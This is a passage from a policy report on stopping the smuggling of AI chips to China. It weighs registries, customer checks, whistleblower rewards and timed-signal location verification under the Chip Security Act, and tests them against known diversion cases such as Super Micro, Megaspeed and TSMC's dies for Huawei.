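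Location is harder to verify near China's borders. Fuzhou is about 250 kilometres from Taipei, so a server in Taipei would have to receive a chip's reply in under 1.7 milliseconds to rule out Fuzhou as the chip's location. CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, but not to distinguish two data centres in the same city.

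### What a location check adds to a registry

A registry records where a chip should be, and a timed signal tests whether it is there. Random inspections can reveal that some chips are missing, but BIS would need far more inspections to find out which ones. Timed signals could test every connected chip each day at little extra cost, and BIS could look up in the registry whom to ask about a failed test. Without a registry, BIS might learn that a chip was in Malaysia but not know that its owner had promised to keep it in Norway.

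A correct reply does not show who owns or uses the chip. If a company in Kuala Lumpur secretly sold its servers to a Chinese-owned firm across the city, every reply would still arrive on time. Replies would also arrive on time if the Chinese retailer switched its rented servers from recommending products to training a language model.

A smuggler could also disconnect the chips. BIS would then know only that they were not responding, which also happens when chips break, sit in warehouses or run in secure facilities with no internet connection. Suppose a registry lists a million exported chips, 0.5 per cent of them fail to respond in a given week for innocent reasons, and smugglers have taken and disconnected another 1,000. BIS then has 6,000 chips to explain, one in six of them smuggled. If 90 per cent of the innocent cases clear up within a month, waiting that long cuts the list to 1,500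 chips, two-thirds of them smuggled, but it also gives the smugglers time to hide them.

Timed signals therefore detect a diversion but do not prevent it. A chip that has stopped responding can still train models in Shenzhen unless somebody can switch it off, a power that most current proposals avoid. A technically skilled smuggler might extract the secret keys from 1,000 chips and load them into a small computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would keep responding for all of them. Nobody is sure that today's chips could keep their keys secret from such an attacker.

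### How close the technology is

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, estimates GPU locations from message delays and from telemetry, the operating data that servers send back (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). The tool is free (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). NVIDIA made it compulsory for GPU rental companies outside the United States but gave no start date (Voltgrid News). The company will also send inspectors to check sites in person (Udinmwen, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, 2026), so it evidently does not consider the software sufficient by itself.

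In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. NVIDIA's representatives put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

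Both statements could be accurate. Timing a reply from a cooperative customer is ordinary network engineering, and NVIDIA's tool suggests that it works at scale. It is much harder to show that the system would withstand a smuggler with $40 million in chips and a team of engineers. The hundred thousand chips NVIDIA already covers provide little evidence either way, because their owners had no obvious reason to cheat. A better test would be to pay skilled attackers to try to fool the system before any law relied on it.

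### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require some form of check on exported AI chips. The original bill, from May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to introduce the requirement. By July, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) had extended the deadline to one year. An August version from the US House of Representatives (2025) still required a mechanism "that permits location verification" and imposed a notification duty on companies with export licences.

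The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill in March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to *HR-3447-119*, a page on a website that summarises bills. In June its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a further revision for inclusion in the annual defence bill. His text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would require any covered chip sent to a foreign country, or transferred within one, to have a "chip security mechanism". It accepts several kinds:

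- regular audits or inventories at the chip's approved destination;
- regular statements by an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another firm that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that it can account for all its chips;
- timed signals from a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that gives Commerce "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

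Commerce would choose the mechanism and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. A large American cloud company might only have to make a statement, provided it certified that it kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Commerce could require timed signals from a new company in Malaysia. This would sensibly direct effort towards risky buyers, but it could also leave a bill widely described as a tracking law relying on the promises and paperwork that supporters of tracking distrust.

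The June text sets these deadlines, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

| Deadline | What Commerce has to do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Begin assessing possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations |
| 1 year | Issue a final rule and require the mechanisms |
| 2 years, then yearly for three years | Assess whether the mechanisms need improving |
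| Up to 2 years after an assessment | Require improved mechanisms, if it chooses to |

If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, exporters might not have to comply until December 2027. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that improved mechanisms might not arrive until about four years after enactment. Rehman, an AI safety campaigner who disclaims legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so owners could prepare for them. Commerce's regulations could solve this by requiring surprise visits.

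The reporting duty became weaker between March and June. In the March version, which Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" a requirement to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place. In the June version, the rule "may include" one. The requirement would also cover evidence of tampering and give companies reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism. If Commerce left out the requirement, a data centre could discover that 200 chips had stopped responding without having to tell BIS. Commerce should include it, because location checks have little value if the government isn't told when they fail.

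The partial registry described earlier is still optional in the June text, though Commerce could demand the information for it from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing exported chips. Rehman thinks the registry should be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify an international treaty on AI. The June text contains no reward for whistleblowers.

The bill's June text does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States. Servers like the Arizona company's might therefore leave the country without a mechanism, and a smuggler would not install one. NVIDIA could close much of this gap by putting the same software on every chip it sells, but American customers would then have to accept it too.

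The June text also does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to the hardware or anything that hinders a chip's performance, such as a kill switch. Breaking the new rules would carry the same penalties as breaking other export controls. Commerce could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

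### The defence bill in December 2026

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the Chip Security Act to the defence bill. Faisal reports that two companion bills accompanied it. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips.

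On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the combined text, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which runs to more than 4,000 pages. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The article mentions neither a registry nor rewards for informants, but a short news report on such a long bill could easily omit an optional record-keeping power. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) says the bill takes language from the three Acts, so its terms may differ from those of June.

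The House Rules Committee was due to consider the bill on 9 December, and the House could vote that week. The bill would then go to the Senate for a vote, and then to the president. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, which makes the bill a promising route. Techkoll reports some concern that linking it to a temporary year-end budget measure could raise the risk of a government shutdown.

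### What the industry expects to lose

Chip companies' largest losses so far have come from restrictions on sales. When the US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell, and AMD expected to lose about $1.5 billion in revenue that year. NVIDIA now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, according to Faisal.

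NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the losses hurt the United States as well as the company. According to Techkoll, he told Congress in December 2026 that China should be able to buy earlier generations of American technology so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure. He thinks a ban gives Huawei customers and time to improve. Senator Jim Banks, who champions the AI Overwatch Act, says NVIDIA spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill, which would have restricted exports.

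This is an argument about how strict the controls should be. A registry or a timed signal would not forbid any sale that is now legal, so advocates can reasonably reply that most of these losses are irrelevant to tracking. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act go further and say tracking would help exporters. According to the original House bill, reproduced on Congress.wiki, better security would allow more flexible controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. The June text would have Commerce recommend such changes to Congress but does not guarantee them, so a company that paid for tracking might get no easier terms.

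Tracking would also threaten sales in a way the industry has less reason to advertise, because a chip designer receives the full price of a chip that a smuggler later takes to China. At $40,000 each, the 450,000 chips in the smuggling estimate cited earlier would be worth $18 billion. If NVIDIA can sell every chip it makes, effective tracking would move those chips to lawful buyers and cost the company very little. If demand weakened, NVIDIA would lose those sales. This possible loss is one reason to have someone other than NVIDIA check the results of its tracking software.

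### What compliance might cost

The Semiconductor Industry Association's objection that tracking is untested also concerns cost. If Congress makes a method compulsory before engineers know how often it fails, exporters cannot predict how many false alarms they will have to handle. In the invented example of a million exported chips, 5,000 chips stopped responding each week for innocent reasons. If each case took half an hour to explain, companies would need about 60 full-time staff, at a cost of perhaps $9 million a year, which is small compared with the $40 billion the chips would be worth.

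The sum leaves out costs that could be larger. A supplier might delay a shipment while lawyers worked out whether a new customer's network met the rule. A hospital or bank that keeps its servers off the internet might have to pay for visits from auditors. Small cloud companies would spend more per chip to comply than Microsoft would. Commerce would have to estimate the costs before it proposed regulations, and it would be wise to publish separate figures for small operators.

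Some critics think existing methods are enough. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, argued in June 2025 that fears of smuggling were exaggerated because AI chips come in two-ton server racks eight feet tall, which someone could count by visiting the data centre. Counting racks is easy, but it requires inspectors, and BIS had hardly any officers in Southeast Asia. It would also miss any servers or chips that smugglers had removed from the racks. Remote checks need few staff, which their advocates see as a major advantage.

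The claim that smuggling is rare has become harder to defend. Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but in December 2026 he told senators that computers with NVIDIA chips were being smuggled into China.

### Security holes and customers' trust

Engineers' most technical objection is that a feature built to watch smugglers could also help an attacker. American and allied governments buy the same chips as everyone else, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that a hostile state could exploit a flaw in the mechanism to find, and possibly disable, chips in military systems or critical infrastructure. NVIDIA's chief security officer similarly wrote in August 2025 that kill switches and hidden access would be a gift to hackers. He compared them to the Clipper chip, an encryption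 chip with built-in government access that the US government planned to put in telephones in the 1990s. The plan failed partly because researchers found flaws in the chip.

The risk depends on what the mechanism can do. A timed signal only requires a chip to sign a random number, not to reveal its workload or accept any command. An attacker who broke into the central database could still learn where the chips were, which would be serious for a military site. But if the system had no power to turn off chips, the break-in alone would not let the attacker do so. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy was responding to an earlier Senate bill, which told the government to study ways of modifying how chips function. The June text moved away from this by not requiring kill switches.

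Critics have some reason to fear that a modest mechanism will expand. According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and a system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. This check could stop smuggled chips from working, which timed signals alone cannot do, but a fault in the licensing system or an attack on it might also stop a hospital's chips. Congress should decide on licensing separately, using separate evidence, because it changes both the benefit and the danger.

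Customers may object even if the mechanism is secure. In July 2025, after American politicians had begun to discuss location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chips. NVIDIA denied that there were any. The regulator may have had political motives, but a bank in Jakarta could still read about the dispute, worry about what data its American servers were sending to the United States, and perhaps buy a Chinese chip instead if a good enough one were available. NVIDIA would then lose the sale, and Washington would lose the information and influence that come with an American product.

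NVIDIA's conduct is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. By making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for many foreign cloud companies, it has bet that they will accept monitoring and keep buying. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. NVIDIA imposed the wider requirement a few days before Huang faced senators, so political pressure probably influenced the decision. Customers have had little time to respond, and their orders over the next year or two will be better evidence than either side's predictions. For now, customers who want NVIDIA's newest chips have few substitutes, though that could change as Huawei's products improve.

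The Chinese government objects to the whole package. In July 2026 its embassy in Washington said that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served nobody's interest (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A regular location check would hardly disrupt a legal shipment. The complaint applies more strongly to the bans on selling chips and chipmaking machines that are in the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act.

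### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much lost business a given gain in security is worth. But much of it depends on four factual questions that nobody has yet answered well.

It is unclear how often records match the actual chips. Supporters of a registry expect false entries to conflict with someone else's report, while supporters of hardware tracking expect competent smugglers to make their reports agree. Many companies suspect that most mismatches would be clerical errors. BIS could test these views by making unannounced visits to check a few hundred randomly chosen exported chips and publishing how many were missing and why. If nearly all the chips were in place, an expensive tracking system would be hard to justify.

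The sides also disagree about whether insiders would report diversions. If most people who see one would report it for a reward, BIS could learn about owners, users and purposes, which it cannot determine from timed signals. If almost none would, BIS needs evidence that does not depend on insiders. American companies fear that many people would send tips but few would know anything useful. Counting tips would not settle the question, because BIS would also need to know how many of the diversions it discovered by other means insiders had seen but not reported.

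Advocates and companies also disagree about whether American rules can be enforced on foreign sellers. A timed signal can easily reach a chip in Malaysia, but if the chip stops responding, someone has to enter the building or punish the owner. Advocates point out that NVIDIA can refuse new stock to a dealer who will not cooperate. Companies reply that a dealer with other suppliers can ignore the threat and take business from those who obey. The answer probably varies by country, and it depends on how many dealers would lose more from being cut off than they earn from smuggling.

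A complete register of chip owners could show which companies have enough computing power to train a very capable model, and Rehman would use the same records to verify a future treaty. The register would be much less informative if developers rented their chips through intermediaries, spread training across many small sites or needed only a few hundred chips to build something dangerous. To stop shipments to China, BIS has to know where chips are, but a government that wanted to limit dangerous AI would also have to find out what the chips were computing.

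## Would these tools have caught the known smuggling cases?

Known smuggling cases offer some evidence on these questions. Prosecutors, journalists and researchers have described who bought the chips, who checked the buyers and what the checks missed. Much of this is still allegation, and courts have tested very little of it.

### How many chips have reached China

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. They thought the true figure could be between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. In October 2023, they had put a 50% chance on a concerted effort bringing in more than 12,500 chips in 2024.

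They modelled two smuggling routes, broke each into factors such as the number of dealers and the chips each dealer sells in a year, and took the values from press reports. The research group Epoch AI later used some of these inputs. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that there were probably between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying middle values of about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips gives 120,000 chips, close to the published median. The two lowest values give about 8,000, and the two highest give 1.8 million. These ranges rest on small samples. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and contacted 25, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11.

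As a cross-check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for single cards. Sellers who gave stock figures had about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If the other sellers had just as many and the listings were genuine, the total would be roughly 100,000 chips. They call the data patchy and probably unreliable, but they also expect the largest sales never to appear online.

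Epoch AI's own estimate runs to the end of 2025 and uses H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this unit is a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100. Epoch AI started with allegations of diverted or missing chips in indictments and news reports, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to allow for undetected schemes.

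The second adjustment matters most. Suppose that 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. The true total is then 520,000 if investigators notice a quarter of all smuggling, about 160,000 if they notice 80 per cent, and 1.3 million if they notice 10 per cent. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. Its middle value of 25 per cent comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

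This calculation gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and a separate one based on China's resale market gave about 700,000. Epoch AI combined them into an estimate of 660,000. Its comparison with the two earlier estimates gives these medians, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets:

| Estimate | Period | Physical chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
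| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips, which appears to be ChinaTalk's. If so, the figure is in H100-equivalents, and the number of physical chips is closer to 380,000.

The agreement between the three estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI based much of its resale calculation on their model. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for about nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of allegations, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

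Customs data provide a more independent check. In September 2026 Juniewicz reported, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $40,000 to $50,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would cover 64,000 to 80,000 chips. Smuggling could explain the difference, but customs offices often credit imports to the country where the goods were made, so servers built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could also create a gap.

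Researchers have traced far fewer individual shipments. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the investigative non-profit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The report also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips within about six months. Kondi considers it almost certain that these counts understate the true volume.

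NVIDIA has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. Smuggling could therefore have little effect on NVIDIA's sales but a large effect on Chinese AI developers.

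### Super Micro's servers and the replicas

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert an American manufacturer's servers to China. Scannell identifies the manufacturer as Super Micro Computer, a California company, in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*. The three charged were Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

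Prosecutors allege that the defendants directed a Southeast Asian firm, identified only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York). Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, and much of this equipment allegedly went on to China in unmarked boxes. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went there within a few weeks in April and May 2025. Press reports identify Company-1 as OBON, a company in Bangkok (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*).

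Super Micro's compliance team reviewed the orders, but the defendants allegedly gave it false documents. The company audited the stored servers in August 2025, and the Commerce Department inspected them in December. Prosecutors say the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas for the audit, then reused some of them, with serial-number labels attached, for the government's visit.

The scheme began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), so the charges came about 29 months later. BIS had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the charges, as Epoch AI notes. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, but prosecutors still have to prove their case against Liaw and Chang. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers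 to China* (2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

A registry of printed serial numbers would probably have missed this scheme. People at the seller and the buyer allegedly gave the same account, so their entries would have matched each other and the labels on the replicas. Requiring each chip to sign a random number after installation would have worked much better, because a non-working replica cannot do so. Missing signatures could have exposed the scheme within months of the first deliveries in 2024. If half of Company-1's servers had gone to China, checking five at random would have had a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

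A check on the buyer's premises should also have raised doubts. Grunewald calculates that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts in total. The seller could have stopped the later orders by asking for a power contract, even if the first few orders looked reasonable. However, one of the accused was the seller's senior vice president for business development, so the result of the check would have had to go to someone he could not overrule.

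A whistleblower reward might have prompted an insider to come forward at almost any time. Logistics workers repackaged the servers, someone supplied thousands of replicas, and a security camera filmed people preparing the replicas. Prosecutors did not say in their announcement what first alerted investigators, so an insider may have tipped them off without a reward.

Location verification would have given the clearest warning. At the average price implied by Epoch AI's figures, $510 million buys about 16,000 chips. If that many chips belonging to one customer had stopped responding within a few weeks, routine breakdowns would have been a very unlikely explanation. BIS would have had strong grounds to act by May 2025, ten months before the charges.

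### An anonymous tip in Singapore

In early 2025, Singapore's authorities arrested three people suspected of misstating the final destination of servers worth $390 million, which had gone to Malaysia. Epoch AI's list of allegations includes $250 million of chips under the name of Aperia, a Singaporean cloud company, and $140 million under the name of an individual. These two entries add up to $390 million, so they probably describe the same case. In the list, they total about 15,600 chips.

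Aperia was one of NVIDIA's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, according to Grunewald. Its chief executive is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty. No court has established where the servers went or what the suppliers knew.

The arrests followed an anonymous tip, so tips can expose large schemes. The informant's identity and motives are not public, so it is unclear whether a reward would have produced the tip sooner.

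A stricter customer check might have achieved less here than in the Super Micro case. A recognised cloud company has staff, a trading history and a good reason to order thousands of chips, so the seller would have had to check the site in Malaysia as well as the buyer. A registry would have required the Malaysian recipient to confirm the transfer and the data centre to confirm the installation. If the servers never reached a data centre, the second confirmation would have been overdue within weeks, unless the data centre's operator also lied.

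Timed signals would have shown whether the chips were running in Malaysia. They could also have helped the defence. If the servers are lawfully in a Malaysian data centre, a signed reply from each chip would be much better evidence than an invoice.

### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's testimony

Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that buys NVIDIA servers and rents them out, including to the Chinese company Alibaba. From 2023 to November 2025 it reportedly imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Renting them to Chinese companies was generally legal at the time. US officials suspect that some of the chips also went to China, which Megaspeed categorically denies.

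NVIDIA audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and, according to Grunewald, found about 86,000 chips but not the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that NVIDIA said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. NVIDIA later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had "counted every one". NVIDIA has not published how many chips it found in the warehouses. Grunewald estimates that roughly 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China legally since Washington agreed to allow those sales in December 2025, which is fewer than the disputed 50,000.

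The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Huang admitted to a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of connections to Chinese intelligence (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang's account of the company changed within two days. On 1 December he told two House committees in writing that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". His written statement for the Senate hearing on 3 December was "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, points out that a later finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict the second version. At the hearing Huang conceded that smuggling was happening but maintained that NVIDIA had followed the rules.

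The change in wording matters because liability often depends on what a seller knew. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the letters showing what the Commerce Department told NVIDIA about Megaspeed. The Senate committee has also authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). If sellers had a duty to check customers, investigators would ask the simpler question of whether NVIDIA had carried out the required checks.

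Such checks would have raised many questions about Megaspeed. Kondi describes a network of owners who may have ties to China. Grunewald notes that only two people were in the company's Singapore office when New York Times journalists visited in 2025, and that most of its directors reportedly worked from China. Alibaba had reportedly lent the company money and taken its Malaysian business as security. A careful seller could have learned some of this before the first large order, but could still have lawfully gone ahead if Megaspeed's headquarters and ultimate parent were outside China. Since November 2026, sales to a data centre with so much Chinese use have required a licence, so the same findings would now have a greater effect.

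The missing 50,000 chips, 37 per cent of Megaspeed's imports, are the strongest test of a registry. Each data-centre operator would have had to confirm which chips it held, so the two operators that had none would have contradicted the record when the chips were due to arrive. Ten random checks of Megaspeed's chips would have had a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one away from its listed address. BIS could also have tested NVIDIA's later claim by comparing the identifiers of the chips in the warehouses with those in the registry. Without that comparison, outsiders have to trust a count by NVIDIA, which sold the chips.

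Location verification would have quickly shown that the chips were not responding. But chips stored in warehouses, where NVIDIA says these were, could not have responded either. BIS would have known which 50,000 chips to look for, but would still have had to visit the warehouses to check for them.

Tips might have helped it choose which warehouses to visit. People who know the business have already talked to journalists. The Information, citing two people who know the former executive, reported that she helped arrange shipments that brought about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. It is unclear how many of these were among the chips Megaspeed bought. If the number is right, the shipments she helped arrange account for about half of Epoch AI's median estimate of physical chips, but the number comes from two unnamed people and no court has examined it.

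### TSMC's chips for Huawei

The TSMC case involved more chips than any other, and it did not require smuggling finished products out of a data centre. According to Grunewald and Fist, TSMC made between two and three million AI chip dies that ended up with Huawei. Huawei needs two dies for each Ascend 910C processor. If three-quarters survive assembly, that is enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million processors, which is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips.

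Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, and the orders to TSMC came through Sophgo. The research firm SemiAnalysis blames weak end-customer checks. TechInsights discovered the connection to Huawei only after the chips had been made, and TSMC was under investigation in June 2025.

A stricter customer check would have had the best chance of preventing this. A foundry sees the design before it makes the chip, so it could have asked why a little-known customer needed millions of large AI dies and who would buy them. BIS's Foundry Due Diligence Rule now pushes foundries to ask. The check would have been most useful before the first production run, because each month of delay after that gave Huawei more dies.

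A registry would have recorded the dies under Sophgo's name, and nothing would have looked wrong until they reached another owner. If Sophgo had reported no sales, an inspector might eventually have asked to see the stock, but Sophgo is in China, where BIS has little freedom to investigate. Location verification would have been useless because Huawei designed the chips and would not have installed an American tracking feature, and because a chip for a Chinese customer is supposed to be in China. An informant at the front company might have revealed the scheme early.

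### An order that passed a site visit

Grunewald and Fist also describe a case that The Information reported from documents and interviews with smugglers. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker, using a newly created Malaysian company as the buyer. The servers went to a rented data centre in Malaysia and left for China some weeks later.

The order was large enough to require an inspection by NVIDIA staff, according to Epoch AI. The inspection could not prevent the diversion, because the servers were moved afterwards. The case resembles the invented Arizona example, except that the buyer's Malaysian company was new and had no business history. A search for its beneficial owner might have raised doubts before the sale. Proof of delivery would not have, because the servers were in fact delivered.

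A registry would also have shown nothing wrong at first, because the address was correct and genuine chips would have produced valid signatures. Later random inspections might easily have missed the order too. If these were the only missing chips in a registry of a million, 300 random checks would have had about a 51 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. A daily timed signal would have revealed their absence almost immediately. The broker's staff and the data-centre workers could have reported the departure just as quickly, if they knew where the servers were going and thought a reward was worth the risk.

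### The cases against the tools

The judgements below assume that each tool was already in force, that it covered the chips concerned and that BIS acted on what it learned.

| Case | Registry | Stricter customer check | Paid informant | Location verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro: $2.5 billion of orders, partly admitted | Yes, within months, if chips had to sign; probably not with printed labels | Probably, once orders outgrew the buyer's power supply | Possible from 2024 | Yes, soon after each shipment |
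| Singapore: $390 million, charges contested | Perhaps, when no data centre confirmed installation | Doubtful, since the buyer had good credentials | An apparently unpaid tip exposed it | Would show whether the chips ran in Malaysia |
| Megaspeed: 50,000 disputed chips, smuggling denied | Yes, it would show which chips were missing and test later counts | Would reveal Chinese links, though most rentals were legal | Possible; insiders spoke to journalists | Would show silence, but not whether chips were stored or smuggled |
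| TSMC and Huawei: two to three million dies | Probably not | Best chance, before production | Possible at the front company | No |
| Malaysian order: $120 million, from press interviews | Only through a later inspection | Perhaps, through the buyer's ownership | Possible within weeks | Yes, within days of departure |

The third assumption, that BIS would have acted, is optimistic. BIS had stopped shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment, and American officials had asked for the Megaspeed audit a year before the hearings. People who already had suspicions would have had better information, which might have shortened the investigations without preventing the earlier shipments.

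Location verification works best for NVIDIA chips that leave a known site, but it would not have helped in the TSMC case. Customer checks can stop a sale earlier, before the chips are made or moved. The registry would have helped most where someone disputed the number of chips, but in the Super Micro case it would have helped only if the chips could prove their identity. The entries for informants are mostly "possible" because the public record shows who could have known about a scheme, but not who would have reported it.

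### Schemes that nobody detected

Only detected cases can be studied, and they are unlikely to be typical. A $2.5 billion scheme involves more people and paperwork than a dealer who moves 20 chips a month, so there are more ways to detect it. Tools that work against large schemes will therefore look more effective in the table than they would be in practice.

Suppose there are 100 schemes, 40 large and 60 small, and investigators uncover 20 of the large ones and five of the small ones. Suppose also that location verification would catch 90 per cent of large schemes but only 40 per cent of small ones, because a few chips that stop responding look like ordinary breakdowns. Location verification would then catch 18 of the 20 known large schemes and two of the five known small ones, for an apparent success rate of 80 per cent. Across all 100 schemes, it would catch 36 large and 24 small, or 60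 per cent.

The bias works in the other direction for existing customer checks. If a dealer refuses a suspicious buyer and the buyer gives up, no chips go missing and there is usually no public case, so the record contains many failed checks and few successful ones. Prosecutions for attempts partly correct this bias. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with trying to obtain chips worth millions of dollars from a Californian company for shipment to China through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026). Such cases still omit buyers whom a dealer turned away without telling anyone.

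Chips found in China could provide a better sample. Kondi's 56 chips became known through the buyers' own procurement records, not through a mistake by a smuggler. If investigators could read the identifiers of such chips, a registry would show each chip's last registered owner, and a few hundred chips might reveal which dealers and countries the undetected schemes use. Collecting the identifiers would be difficult. Grunewald and Fist warn that gathering evidence inside China, especially with the help of Chinese citizens, risks retribution from the state.

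## What comparable rules have achieved in other trades

No government has yet made large-scale use of chip registries, compulsory customer checks by distributors or rewards for reporting chip smuggling. The best evidence on how they would perform comes from other trades. The SEC, the American financial regulator, has paid informants for more than a decade. Banks and firms that set up companies are supposed to identify their customers, and American law requires records for individual guns and packs of medicine.

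### How often a tip to the SEC pays

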